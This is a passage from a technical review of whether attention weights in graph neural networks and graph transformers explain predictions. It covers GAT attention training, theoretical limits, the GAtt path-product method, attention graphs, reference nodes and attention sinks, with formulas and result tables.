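A low score can also mean that the attention never learned to find the relevant part of the graph. Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019) studied this in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, using tasks where they could define the correct weights. Their models give one attention weight to each node, rather than to each edge, and drop nodes whose weight is below a threshold. A node dropped at the input can have no further influence on the prediction, so the weights at least identify what the model ignored. A GAT's weights don't guarantee this, because a GAT never removes a neighbour completely.

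In the Colors task, the model counts the green nodes in a graph, and the correct attention is spread equally over those nodes. In Triangles, it counts triangles, and each node's correct weight is proportional to the number of triangles it belongs to. In the third task, it recognises handwritten digits from graphs of up to 75 image patches, and the correct attention is on the patches that contain ink. The test sets include larger or noisier graphs than the training sets.

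Knyazev and colleagues trained the attention in three ways. Unsupervised attention learns only from the task's labels, as in an ordinary GAT. Supervised attention also gets a penalty for departing from the correct weights. For weakly supervised attention, they first trained a model without attention, removed each node in turn, and measured how much its output changed. With $y$ as the original output and $y_i$ as the output without node $i$, the target weight is

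$$\alpha_i^{\text{WS}} = \frac{|y_i - y|}{\sum_j |y_j - y|}$$

The table gives results for their strongest type of model on the hardest Colors test, the larger Triangles graphs and digits with noise. The first number is the prediction accuracy, and the second is the AUC of the node weights over all the task's test sets. For the model without attention, the AUC comes from the deletion scores in the formula.

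| Attention | Colors | Triangles | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15%, 0.998 | 30%, 0.79 | 80%, 0.72 |
| Unsupervised | 11%, 0.67 | 26%, 0.77 | 80%, 0.78 |
| Weakly supervised | 73%, 0.999 | 30%, 0.88 | 89%, 0.965 |
| Supervised | 75%, 0.998 | 48%, 0.96 | 92%, 1.00 |

Unsupervised attention did not improve accuracy here, and it was much worse at finding the green nodes than node deletion in a model without attention. When given correct attention weights to learn from, the same architecture found them almost perfectly. Attention can therefore mark the right nodes, but training on the task alone often failed to make it do so.

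Knyazev and colleagues traced the failures mainly to initialisation, the random values from which training starts. In Colors, the attention depends on a vector with one entry per colour, and the ideal vector responds only to green. They ran the task 100 times from random starting vectors. Unsupervised models that started far from the ideal ended up attending to the wrong nodes, and longer training did not help. Supervised models recovered from bad starts, but more slowly. Near-perfect accuracy also required near-perfect attention, and accuracy dropped clearly even when the attention had an AUC of 0.99.

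During training, the gradient that reaches the rest of the network through a node is multiplied by that node's attention weight. This creates a feedback loop: if the weight starts out small, the network learns little from the node, and training then does little to raise the weight. With more input features, a good random initialization becomes less likely, and the AUC of the attention weights mostly ended up between 0.6 and 0.8.

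These experiments probably exaggerate the problem for GATs, because dropping a relevant node does more damage than giving it a small weight. Better attention also helped less on real data. On a protein dataset, weak supervision raised accuracy from 75.6% to 76.2%, which is within the variation between runs. There were no correct weights to compare with for this dataset, only pictures of the selected nodes.

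### Why the weights can come out nearly uniform

A GAT may also have too little information to tell a node's neighbours apart. Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues (2022) analysed this in *Graph Attention Retrospective* using a random graph model called the contextual stochastic block model. Each of $n$ nodes belongs to one of two classes with equal probability. Its features are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, centred on $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. An edge joins two nodes with probability $p$ if they are in the same class and $q$ if they are in different classes. When $p$ is larger than $q$, useful attention should give large weights to edges within a class and small weights to edges between classes.

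How well it can do so depends on the ratio $\kappa = \lVert\mu\rVert/\sigma$, the distance of each class's centre from the midpoint in standard deviations. In the "easy" regime, $\kappa$ grows faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$ as the graph gets larger. The classes then hardly overlap, and Fountoulakis and colleagues constructed an attention function that separates the two kinds of edge with high probability. For $p \geq q$, each edge within a class gets a weight of about $2/(np)$, which is 1 divided by the expected number of same-class neighbours, and edges between classes get almost none. These weights would be easy to read, but in the same regime a simple classifier that uses only a node's own features already labels every node correctly.

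In the "hard" regime, $\kappa$ is at most of the order of $\sqrt{\log n}$. The attention function takes only the two nodes' features as input, and when the classes overlap, a pair of nodes from different classes can have the same features as a pair from the same class. Fountoulakis and colleagues proved that every attention mechanism therefore misclassifies at least a fraction $2\,\Phi_c(\kappa)^2$ of the edges between classes, where $\Phi_c(\kappa)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $\kappa$. This lower bound is 19% for $\kappa = 0.5$, 5% for $\kappa = 1$, and 0.1% for $\kappa = 2$.

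A further theorem, on the original GAT score, assumes that $\kappa$, $\sigma$ and the attention parameters stay below fixed limits as the graph grows. Then, for almost all nodes, at least nine tenths of the neighbours in each class get a weight of order $1/|\mathcal{N}_i|$, where $|\mathcal{N}_i|$ is the number of nodes that node $i$ attends to. This happens because the scores of most neighbours fall within a fixed range, so their exponentials do too. The softmax denominator sums one exponential per neighbour, so it grows in proportion to the size of the neighbourhood, and a typical neighbour's weight shrinks accordingly, whatever its class.

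"Of order" allows more variation than "uniform" suggests. If all the scores lie between −1 and 1, the largest weight in a neighbourhood can still be $e^2$, or about seven, times the smallest. The theorem also leaves out up to a tenth of the neighbours in each class, which may have much larger weights. It does rule out a GAT in this regime systematically giving high weights to one class of neighbour and vanishing weights to the other.

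The proofs cover one attention layer, two classes and graphs whose nodes average at least on the order of $\log^2 n$ neighbours. For a graph the size of Cora, $\log^2 n$ is about 62, but the average Cora paper has about four neighbours. Fountoulakis and colleagues expect similar results for sparser graphs and report that experiments on three real datasets support the theory. They acknowledge that real features, such as categories, may not follow a bell curve.

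Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial*, proved that a suitably designed GAT with several layers can classify every node correctly under a much weaker requirement, that $\kappa$ grows faster than $\sqrt{\log n}/\sqrt[3]{n}$. Depth helps partly because averaging over many neighbours cancels some of the noise in their features, which gives later layers clearer inputs to compare. But each of those inputs mixes several nodes, so a weight that separates them well no longer refers to one neighbour's own features.

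Ma and colleagues also worked out when attention helps by comparing the noise in the edges, $(p+q)/(p-q)$, with the noise in the features, $1/\kappa$. Attention is better when the edges are noisier, and plain averaging is better when the features are. If $p = 0.05$, $q = 0.005$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the edge noise is about 1.2 and the feature noise is 2, so a model should weight a node's neighbours equally. Near-uniform weights can be the best available way to make the prediction in such a graph, so they are not a sign of failed training, but they don't single out any neighbour as a reason for the prediction.

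### Reading near-uniform weights

Near-uniform weights hardly distinguish one neighbour from another, although the neighbours may still matter unequally because the vectors they send can differ in length. Ranking the weights hides how close they are. Weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 have a first and a last place, just as 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 do. AUC has the same limitation because it depends only on the order. A picture that scales the thickest line to the largest weight can also exaggerate small differences.

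Comparing weights across the whole graph adds another distortion, because even uniform weights depend on the number of neighbours. The conversion from bonds to atoms that Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues used gives each atom half the sum of the weights on its bonds, counting both directions. For example, a carbon atom might be bonded to one fluorine atom and to two other carbons, each of which has three bonds. If every atom attends equally to its neighbours, and the weight it gives to itself is left out, the fluorine gives 1 to the carbon and receives a third, so its score is 0.67. The central carbon gives out 1 in total and receives 1 from the fluorine and a third from each of the other two carbons, so its score is 1.33. The carbon would be rated twice as important as the fluorine purely because of how the atoms are connected.

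Trained weights are sometimes less uniform than this, and they can differ by layer. In a two-layer GAT that Shin and colleagues trained on the Infection benchmark, one target node's last-layer weights were all about 0.25, while one of its edges had a first-layer weight of 0.9. It is therefore useful to check how concentrated the weights are in each layer and head before averaging them to explain a prediction. A more direct check is to replace the learned weights in the trained model with equal ones. If a prediction hardly changes, the differences between the weights cannot explain it.

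## Tracing weights through the layers with GAtt

Shin and colleagues argue that attention weights looked like poor explanations because researchers had combined them badly. Averaging an edge's weights over the layers ignores where the edge lies in relation to the node whose label needs explaining. Their method, GAtt, multiplies the weights along each path that information takes to that node. It uses only the weights that a GAT already computes, so it needs no extra training. Shin and colleagues released a preprint titled *Revisiting Attention Weights as Interpretations of Message-Passing Neural Networks* in 2024 and published the final version at the AAAI conference in 2025.

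### The computation tree

GAtt starts from the computation tree, which shows everything that feeds into one node's final representation. The target node is the root, and its children are the nodes it attends to in the last layer, including itself. Their children are the nodes they attend to in the layer before, and so on down to the input features.

Take the earlier chain of papers, in which A cites B and B cites C, and a two-layer model that has to label A. The root A has two children, A and B. Below the child A are A and B again, and below the child B are A, B and C. The edge from B to A therefore appears twice in the tree, once in each layer, and the edge from C to B appears once. (Edges here point the way the information flows.)

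Two principles follow from the tree. The first, proximity, is that edges close to the target should tend to get higher scores because they tend to appear more often. The second is that weights from later layers should adjust those from earlier ones. If B gives C a large weight in the first layer but A gives B almost none in the second, little of what C sent can reach A.

Averaging breaks both principles and also includes weights that don't affect the prediction. In the last layer, B computes a weight for C and uses it to update its own representation. The layer average includes this weight, even though A's label does not depend on the update, because no layer remains to carry it from B to A.

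### The formula

Write $\alpha^{(\ell)}_{ij}$ for the weight that node $i$ gives to node $j$ in layer $\ell$, and $L$ for the number of layers. The GAtt score of the edge from $j$ to $i$, for target node $v$, is

$$\Phi_v(j \to i) = \sum_{m=1}^{L}\ \sum_{\substack{(u_m,\dots,u_L)\\ u_m = i,\ u_L = v}} \alpha^{(m)}_{ij} \prod_{\ell=m+1}^{L} \alpha^{(\ell)}_{u_\ell u_{\ell-1}}$$

The outer sum runs over the layers in which the edge could carry a message. The inner sum runs over the routes from $i$ to the target through the remaining layers. Each appearance of the edge in the tree contributes its own weight multiplied by every weight between it and the root. In the last layer, an edge into the target contributes its full weight because there are no further weights to multiply by, and any other edge contributes nothing.

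In a model with two layers, an edge into the target scores

$$\Phi_v(j \to v) = \alpha^{(2)}_{vj} + \alpha^{(2)}_{vv}\,\alpha^{(1)}_{vj}$$

and an edge into some other node $i$ scores $\alpha^{(2)}_{vi}\,\alpha^{(1)}_{ij}$.

In the example from Shin and colleagues, the target's last-layer weights are all about 0.25, including its weight on itself, and one edge into it has a first-layer weight of 0.9. That edge contributes 0.25 directly through the last layer. Its first-layer message reaches the output only through the target's weight on itself, which adds 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The edge's GAtt score is therefore 0.475, while its average weight across the layers is 0.575. The difference is larger one step further out. An edge into one of the target's neighbours with weights of 0.9 in both layers has an average of 0.9, the highest of all, but a GAtt score of only 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225.

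Listing the routes gets expensive. If every node attends to ten nodes, a four-layer tree has 10,000 leaves. An equivalent formula avoids the listing by putting each layer's weights in a matrix $A^{(\ell)}$, with $\alpha^{(\ell)}_{ij}$ in row $i$ and column $j$:

$$\Phi_v(j \to i) = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(m+1)}\big]_{vi}\, A^{(m)}_{ij}$$

For $m = L$ the product in brackets is the identity matrix. Matrix multiplication adds up all the routes between two nodes without listing them, and El and colleagues multiply attention matrices in a similar way in graph transformers. The same shortcut works for richer explanations, such as those from GNN-LRP, a post-hoc explainer that assigns a relevance to every walk through the layers. The number of walks grows exponentially with depth, but Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via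 Message Passing*, regroup the sum over walks so that the computation needed to score a subgraph grows only linearly with the number of layers.

The GAtt score of an edge is the expected number of times a random walk crosses it. The walk starts at the target and moves backwards through the layers, choosing each next node with a probability equal to its attention weight. Because the walk takes one step per layer, the scores of all edges, including each node's link to itself, add up to $L$. In a two-layer model, the walk can cross an edge between two different nodes at most once, so the score is the share of the target's attention that passes through that edge.

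### How well the scores predict an edge's effect

To test faithfulness, Shin and colleagues used 100 target nodes from each of seven datasets. They set an edge's attention score to zero before the softmax and measured how far the model's confidence in its prediction fell. They then correlated these drops with the scores that an attribution method had given the edges.

| Two-layer model on Cora | GAtt | Layer average |
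|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.847 | 0.176 |
| GATv2 | 0.104 | 0.012 |

The improvement is very large for GAT. Squaring the Pearson correlations gives the share of the variation that a linear fit would account for, which is 72% for GAtt and 3% for averaging. Averaged weights alone were therefore not enough to conclude that a GAT's attention is useless as an explanation.

The GATv2 result is much weaker. GAtt still beats averaging, but it accounts for about 1% of the variation, which is too little to rank edges by. GAtt applies the same formula to both models, and GATv2 has the more expressive attention, so these results don't support the idea that more expressive attention is easier to interpret. So far the strong result holds only for the original GAT, and it may not carry over to other attention models.

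### What setting a score to zero does

Part of the gap between the two models may come from the test, which sets an edge's attention score to zero in order to weaken the edge. The softmax exponentiates the scores, and $\exp(0)$ is 1, so the edge still receives attention. If a node attends to two others with scores of 2 and −1, the second gets a weight of 0.047. Raising the second score to zero more than doubles that weight, to 0.119.

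If both neighbours support the predicted class, weakening one lowers the model's confidence and strengthening the other raises it. GAtt scores are never negative, so they cannot match both changes. A mixture of positive and negative attention scores would move the correlation towards zero even if GAtt measured every edge's share perfectly.

This should affect GATv2 more than GAT. GAT applies the LeakyReLU last, which shrinks negative scores to a fifth of their size. A raw value of −1 becomes −0.2, and if the only other score is 2, setting the −0.2 to zero only moves the weight from 0.100 to 0.119. GATv2 applies the LeakyReLU earlier and then multiplies by the vector $a$, so its scores can be strongly negative. This may explain the 0.104, and it would be easy to check by counting how many edges gained weight in the test. Another possible explanation is that attention shares are a worse guide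 to what a GATv2 uses.

The test has a related problem even when all the scores are positive. Adding the same constant to every score in a neighbourhood changes the result of the test, although the weights and the prediction stay the same. For example, a node might attend to four nodes with equal scores, so each has a weight of 0.25. If the scores are all 2, setting one of them to zero cuts its weight to 0.04. If they are all 0, the weight stays at 0.25. If they are all −0.5, the weight rises to 0.35. Two models that make identical predictions with identical weights could therefore get different faithfulness results.

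The intervention differs from both the deletion and the silencing that Di Mauro and colleagues compared. Silencing an edge leaves the other weights unchanged. It is the natural test for GAtt because, in a two-layer model, the GAtt score is exactly the share of attention that silencing the edge would remove. Repeating the experiment with silencing would show whether the GATv2 result comes from the model or from the test.

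### Position or attention

A more basic doubt about the 0.847 is that GAtt would favour edges near the target even if the model had learned nothing about which neighbours matter. Suppose every node attends equally to itself and three neighbours. An edge into the target scores 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.3125, while an edge into one of its neighbours scores 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, a fifth as much. The layer average is 0.25 for both. Edges into the target also tend to have larger effects, because information from more distant nodes is diluted before it reaches the target. GAtt could therefore correlate well with those effects, and averaging poorly, even if the learned weights contributed nothing.

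This is a realistic description of what a GAT learns on Cora. In *A Statistical Characterization of Attentions in Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2019) trained GATs on three citation networks and a protein-interaction dataset, using the code Veličković and colleagues released. Across 100 training runs on Cora, the largest difference between any two weights in a neighbourhood averaged only 0.006 in the first layer and 0.007 in the second. The weights were also nearly uniform on the other two citation networks, in every head and layer Li and colleagues examined.

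Differences that small barely change a GAtt score. In the example with four attended nodes, increasing every relevant weight by 0.006 raises the score of an edge into the target from 0.3125 to about 0.32, while moving the edge one step further out divides the score by five. Shin and colleagues trained their own models, which may have had more varied weights. But in their experiments with several heads, the GAtt scores barely differed between heads, which is consistent with all the heads having close to uniform weights.

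A baseline that kept the tree and the formula but replaced every weight with an equal share, 1 divided by the number of nodes attended to, would settle how much the learned weights add. Shin and colleagues did not include it. Their ablation changes how GAtt combines the weights, which tests the two principles, but it never removes the learned differences between neighbours. If the uniform version also reached about 0.85 on Cora, the result would show the value of tracing routes but almost nothing about attention. Another option is to shuffle the weights within each neighbourhood, which preserves how concentrated they are and removes only the information about which neighbour got which weight.

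GAtt could still be faithful given such a result, but its scores would only reflect the graph's structure, which anyone could determine without the attention weights.

The protein dataset would suit the comparison better. On that dataset, Li and colleagues found that a GAT's weights became more concentrated in deeper layers and that different heads attended to different neighbours, so the GAtt scores and the uniform ones would differ enough to be distinguished in a test.

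### Graphs with a known answer

Shin and colleagues also compared the scores with the correct edges on synthetic graphs and report that GAtt was much more accurate than averaging. The *Source code for GAtt* includes demonstrations on BA-Shapes and Infection. In the Infection example, edges with high GAtt scores follow the correct path to the target more closely than edges with high averages do.

On BA-Shapes, position could again explain much of the success, since the correct edges lie close to the target. If the nodes have no distinguishing features, the weights are uniform and GAtt becomes a random walk much like personalized PageRank.

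Infection is a harder test for GAtt because, when the target is two steps from an infected node, the correct path includes an edge that doesn't touch the target. In a two-layer model, that edge's score is its first-layer weight multiplied by the target's last-layer weight on the node in between, so it can never exceed that last-layer weight. If the target's last-layer weights are all equal, as in the example with weights of 0.25, every edge into the target outranks every edge further out, whatever the first layer has learned. An edge from an irrelevant neighbour would then rank above the edge from the infected node.

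The formula can rank the whole path first only if the last layer gives the right neighbour more weight than the others. With weights of 0.9 at both steps, the outer edge scores 0.81, and the target's other neighbours share at most 0.1. A good result on Infection is therefore better evidence about attention than one on BA-Shapes, although the uniform baseline would be useful here too.

### What the product of weights leaves out

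GAtt traces how much attention reaches the target, but not the values passed along the way. In the chain of papers, for example, the starting values are 0, 3 and 9, and each node takes a plain average. A attends to two nodes with weights of 1/2, B attends to three with weights of 1/3, and A ends up with 2.75.

| Edge | Layer average | GAtt | Share of A's final value that passed through it |
|---|---|---|---|
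| B to A | 0.50 | 0.75 | 100% |
| C to B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 55% |
| A to B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0% |

GAtt gives the last two edges the same score, although one carried more than half of the result and the other carried nothing because A started at 0. The route from C has a weight of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and multiplying that by C's value of 9 gives the 1.5 that C contributed. The weights are correct, but a node's contribution also depends on its starting value.

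GAtt scores also don't distinguish edges that support a prediction from edges that count against it. A neighbour may push the model away from the class it predicts, so that weakening the edge raises the model's confidence, but the edge's GAtt score is still positive. This is a minor problem on Cora, where papers mostly cite others on the same topic. It would matter more in a graph whose edges often join nodes of different classes.

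Other methods keep the factors that GAtt leaves out. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) describes one called GOAt, which expands a network's output into a sum of products. Each product follows one path and includes the input feature at its start, the entries of the weight matrices along the way, the pattern of active and inactive units, and the edges themselves. GAtt is much simpler to compute and read, but it summarizes only the attention weights.

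With several heads, a route can pass through any head in one layer and any head in the next. Averaging the heads' matrices within each layer and then multiplying gives the same result as multiplying along every combination of heads and then averaging. Both methods weight all heads equally, even though a later layer may not use some of them. This hardly matters on Cora, because the heads are so alike, but on the protein data the heads attend to different neighbours, so their average might not describe any of them well.

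Graph-level tasks, which Shin and colleagues also consider, raise another difficulty because they have no single target node. If the model labels a graph by averaging the final representations of all the graph's nodes, the corresponding edge score is the average of the GAtt scores over all possible targets. Every edge is then close to some targets and far from others, so most of the advantage from proximity disappears. In a graph where every node has the same number of neighbours, uniform attention weights would give every edge the same score. A good result in graph classification would therefore be harder to attribute to an edge's position, so graph classification is useful for testing whether attention itself is informative.

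### Later work

No independent replication or extension of GAtt seems to have appeared by December 2026, and the wider debate has changed little. *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) still describes a consensus that attention weights are unreliable as faithful attributions, but its source is a 2023 survey that predates GAtt. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) calls the question contested and draws on Jain and Wallace's dispute with Wiegreffe and Pinter, which concerned language models.

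The closest new experiment, in *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?* (2026), tests a related question on graphs with several types of node. In such a graph, a meta-path is a sequence of types, such as paper–author–paper, which links two papers by the same person. Some GNNs compute a separate representation for each meta-path and use attention to combine them. The paper compares these attention weights with how much each meta-path contributes to the model's performance, measured by intervening on it, and reports that the two match in some cases but not in others. The mismatches occur even though the weights rank whole types of connection and enter at a single step, which avoids the problem of tracing routes that GAtt addresses.

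## Attention in graph transformers and whether the most-attended nodes matter

Explanations based on a GAT's weights follow the graph's edges, but attention in a graph transformer can link any two nodes. El and colleagues mapped this attention in small graph transformers and found that some nodes attracted attention from all the others. To test whether such nodes affect the predictions, other researchers have removed nodes or the attention they receive.

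### Attention graphs

To build an attention graph, El and colleagues average the attention matrices of a layer's heads and then multiply these averages across layers. For a model with two layers,

$$A = A^{(2)} A^{(1)}$$

Row $i$ of the result sums to 1 and shows how much node $i$ attends to each node, directly or through another node. In the earlier chain of papers, where each paper averages over itself and its neighbours, A's row is 0.42 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.17 for C. GAtt multiplies the same matrices to score the edges that information crosses, while an attention graph scores pairs of start and end nodes, whether or not an edge joins them.

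El and colleagues justified averaging across heads by showing that the weights of heads in the same layer were positively correlated in every model. The correlation was weakest for unrestricted attention, so the average describes the individual heads least well there.

They trained four types of model: the neighbours-only, distance-biased and unrestricted ones introduced earlier, and one that gives neighbours fixed weights, as a GCN does. Each had one or two layers and one or two heads.

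The seven datasets are the citation networks Cora and Citeseer, two networks of Wikipedia articles (Chameleon and Squirrel), and the web pages of three universities (Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin). They differ in how often an edge joins two nodes of the same class. In Cora, 81% of edges do, compared with 11% in Texas.

To compare attention with the input graph, El and colleagues kept only the highest entries of each attention graph, about as many as there are real edges. They then computed an F1 score, which here is close to the share of selected pairs that are real edges. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the four model sizes and the accuracy of the largest model. The "random pairs" column gives the overlap expected from picking the same number of pairs at random.

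| Dataset | Random pairs | F1, unrestricted | F1, distance-biased | Accuracy, unrestricted | Accuracy, distance-biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.1% | 0.1–0.4% | 37–62% | 69% | 86% |
| Citeseer | 0.1% | 0.1–0.7% | 28–42% | 69% | 74% |
| Chameleon | 0.7% | 0.4–1.2% | 28–59% | 50% | 63% |
| Squirrel | 0.8% | 0.1–0.5% | 49–86% | 36% | 44% |
| Cornell | 0.9% | 0.2–1.3% | 44–61% | 70% | 62% |
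| Texas | 1.0% | 0.6–3.7% | 45–58% | 77% | 75% |
| Wisconsin | 0.8% | 1.0–1.5% | 41–59% | 81% | 78% |

Unrestricted attention overlapped with the graph about as much as random pairs would, and on Squirrel it overlapped less. The unrestricted model's formula has no term for the edges, so the model can reproduce the graph only as far as linked nodes have similar features. The distance-biased model's overlap is partly built in, since its bias raises the scores of direct neighbours most. Its F1 scores were lower with two layers than with one. That drop would be expected even if every layer attended only to neighbours, because the product of two such layers also reaches nodes two steps away.

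The overlap between the attention graph and the input graph does not measure faithfulness. A model may ignore the edges and use distant nodes, in which case a faithful attention graph would differ from the input graph.

El and colleagues also concluded that models can reach similar accuracy with very different attention. That holds on the three university datasets, but these have only 183 to 251 pages each, and accuracy on them varied by up to ten points between runs. On the other four datasets, the distance-biased model was 5 to 17 points more accurate. *Less is More* (2024) offers a reason for the gap on networks like Cora, where linked nodes tend to share a class. It argues that node classification on such networks benefits more from local structure, and that global attention can direct weight away from that structure. The university results still matter because two equally accurate models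 may need different explanations for the same prediction.

### Reference nodes

In the unrestricted models' attention matrices, a few columns were bright, meaning that the nodes they represent received high attention from all the others. El and colleagues call these reference nodes and suggest that the model classifies each node by comparing it with them. The bright columns were clearest in two-layer models and on Chameleon and Squirrel. The distance-biased models had a bright diagonal instead, meaning that nodes mostly attended to themselves. El and colleagues take this as a sign that these models rely on a node's own features.

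*SGFormer* (2023) had interpreted similar bright columns in a different graph transformer as important "information source" nodes that strongly influence the rest. But a bright column shows only that the weights are high. El and colleagues mapped attention but did not test whether removing a reference node or changing its weight would change predictions.

Their maps also cannot show whether the weights on the reference nodes vary with the attending node, because they reduce every weight to high or low. Classifying nodes by comparison requires this variation. If every attending node gave the reference nodes the same weights, attention would add the same vector to every node, and a constant could replace it.

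Shirzad and Sutherland (2026), in *Global Communication or Graph-Specific Memory?*, tested a related replacement in graph transformers that compress the whole graph into a fixed-size memory, from which each node then reads. On a benchmark with a single graph, such as Cora, this memory is the same at every test, so they removed the step that computes it and learned the memory directly as a parameter. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy included zero. In the other two, accuracy differed by 2.0 and 2.4 points, in opposite directions.

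High accuracy on a single fixed graph is therefore weak evidence that a model needed distant nodes, since it may have used them to compute something it could have stored. The experiment does not cover the full softmax attention that El and colleagues used, which keeps a separate key and value for every node.

A line or a diagonal may even mean that attention has little effect. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) analyses both as ways for a transformer to switch attention off, and reports that diagonal patterns are common in pretrained transformers. If so, the reference nodes would be unlikely to explain a prediction.

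El and colleagues note that multiplying attention matrices ignores the nonlinear functions between layers, and that combining all heads and layers into one matrix may oversimplify what the model does. They also acknowledge that they studied only node classification, with at most two layers and two heads. The product also omits the residual connection, which adds each node's own representation to the output of attention. A weight of 0.9 on a reference node therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the new representation came from that node.

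### Adding and removing the highest-ranked nodes

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) had already run the kind of test that attention graphs still lack. They used Graphormer, which the distance-biased version imitates, on handwritten digits turned into graphs of image patches and on BACE, a set of molecules that may inhibit an enzyme. The attention methods they scored included rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers much as an attention graph does, and one that used only the last layer's weights, averaged over heads.

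In the first test, they started from an empty graph and added the highest-ranked nodes first. A good ranking raises the probability of the correct class quickly, so a higher score is better. In the second test, they removed the lowest-ranked nodes first and measured the squared change in the model's output, so a lower score is better.

| Ranking | Digits, adding | Digits, removing | BACE, adding | BACE, removing |
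|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.324 | 69.8 | 0.624 | 1.95 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.862 | 45.8 | 0.620 | 1.99 |
| Rollout | 0.358 | 115.2 | 0.653 | 1.77 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.948 | 17.5 | 0.707 | 1.61 |

On the digits, multiplying attention across layers (rollout) made it much worse. Rollout barely beat a random order in the first test and did far worse than one in the second, while last-layer attention did well in the first. On BACE, rollout was slightly better than random and last-layer attention was no better than random. Ali and colleagues attribute the weak results on the digits to attention-based methods marking background patches as relevant. The success of GAtt on a two-layer GAT therefore does not carry over to graph transformers in general.

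The last row is Ali and colleagues' own method, which works backwards through the network, dividing up the output score. At an attention head, it treats the attention weights as fixed and gives each node a share based on its weight multiplied by the vector it sends. This method was best in all four columns, which supports counting the vectors as well as the weights. These tests also have the out-of-distribution problem, because they use nearly empty graphs.

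### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a node or token that receives a large share of the attention. The term comes from language models. In Llama 3.1 405B, for example, nearly 80% of heads concentrate on the start-of-text marker, which has no meaning of its own.

Softmax makes a node's attention weights sum to one, even when none of the inputs are useful to a head. If one token's value vector has a very small norm, as with BERT's separator token, a head can put its attention there with little effect on the output. Such a token, called an attention sink, would make an attention-based explanation misleading because the highest weight would fall on an input the model hardly used.

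Bismuth (2026), in *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, measured whether sinks form in graph transformers and whether they matter to predictions. Most of the experiments use ZINC, a dataset of molecules with about 23 atoms each, where the model predicts a number related to solubility. They compare two architectures:

- GRIT has no message passing, so information moves between atoms only through attention. It represents the graph's structure through the probabilities that random walks lead from one atom to another.
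- GraphGPS combines message passing along the bonds with ordinary dot-product attention between all atoms.

The sink score of node $j$ is the attention it receives, averaged over all $n$ nodes that attend:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u} A_{uj}$$

Bismuth counts a node as a sink in a head if the node's score exceeds 0.3, about seven times an equal share among 23 atoms. The sink rate is the largest fraction of heads that share one sink, averaged over the test molecules, in the layer where sinks are most common. With 95% confidence intervals, it was 0.090 ± 0.028 for GRIT (three training runs) and 0.415 ± 0.194 for GraphGPS (five runs). Three small language models scored 0.95 to 1.00 on texts of the same length.

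GRIT also appeared to form fewer sinks on larger graphs. When Bismuth divided a dataset of peptides into four groups by size, the sink rate fell from 0.238 in the smallest group to 0.045 in the largest. Part of this decline comes from the fixed threshold, because the threshold of 0.3 is about 17 times an equal share of attention on 56 nodes but 74 times on 245. As graphs grew, the most-attended node's score rose from 7.4 to 16.1 times an equal share. Ranking the nodes of a large graph by attention could therefore still show one node well above the rest, even where this measure finds no sink.

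### Three limits on the attention a node can receive

Bismuth proved three upper bounds on the sink score to find out whether something about graphs prevents sinks. The first comes from symmetry. A model that doesn't depend on node order must treat interchangeable nodes alike, so if $m$ nodes are interchangeable, each can receive at most $1/m$ of the attention. An atom in a ring of six identical atoms can receive at most a sixth, which is below the threshold.

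Trained models spread their attention evenly over such rings, as the bound requires. But Laplacian eigenvectors, a common way to encode position, have arbitrary signs that can break the symmetry. A dot-product transformer with this encoding gave 0.999 of its attention to a single node in a ring of identical ones. An explanation based on that weight would highlight an atom that differs from the others only because of an arbitrary choice in the encoding.

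The second bound comes from locality. Suppose no node sends more than a fraction $\lambda$ of its attention further than one step. If node $j$ and its neighbours number $b$ in total, then

$$s_j \leq \lambda + (1-\lambda)\frac{b}{n}$$

For an atom with three neighbours in a molecule of 23 atoms, $b$ is 4. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the bound is 0.26, so the atom could not be a sink. But in the trained models the median $\lambda$ was at least 0.91, which gives a bound of 0.93 and rules out almost nothing.

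The third bound depends on the scores. Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between the highest and lowest score that any one node gives out. A node receives the most attention when its score is $\Delta$ above all the others and those are equal. The softmax then gives

$$s_j \leq \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n - 1}$$

Setting the right side to at least 0.3 and solving for the gap gives

$$\Delta \geq \ln\frac{0.3\,(n-1)}{0.7}$$

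For 23 nodes, the required gap is $\ln(0.3 \times 22/0.7) = \ln 9.43$, or about 2.24. As a check, $9.43/(9.43 + 22)$ is 0.30. A model whose scores stay within a range of 2 therefore cannot form a sink on a molecule of this size. For 269 nodes, the required gap is 4.74.

None of the three bounds explains the difference between the architectures. On real molecules, the symmetry and locality bounds ruled out a sink in at most 5.1% of heads in any run. GRIT has a built-in cap on its score gap, but the cap ranged from 2.7 to 11.7 across layers, which is high enough to allow sinks.

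### How the score decides whether sinks form

The two architectures compute their scores differently:

$$z^{\text{dot}}_{uj} = \frac{q_u^{\top}k_j}{\sqrt{h}}, \qquad z^{\text{GRIT}}_{uj} = a^{\top}\min\big\{5,\ \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ssq}((q_u + k_j)\odot w_{uj}) + b_{uj}\big)\big\}$$

In the dot product, $q_u$ is the query of the attending node, $k_j$ is the key of the attended node, and $h$ is the number of entries in each. GRIT adds the query and key, then multiplies the sum entry by entry by $w_{uj}$, which depends on how the two nodes are related in the graph. It then takes the signed square root (ssq) of each entry, adds $b_{uj}$, and limits each entry to between 0 and 5. A learned vector $a$ reduces the result to one number.

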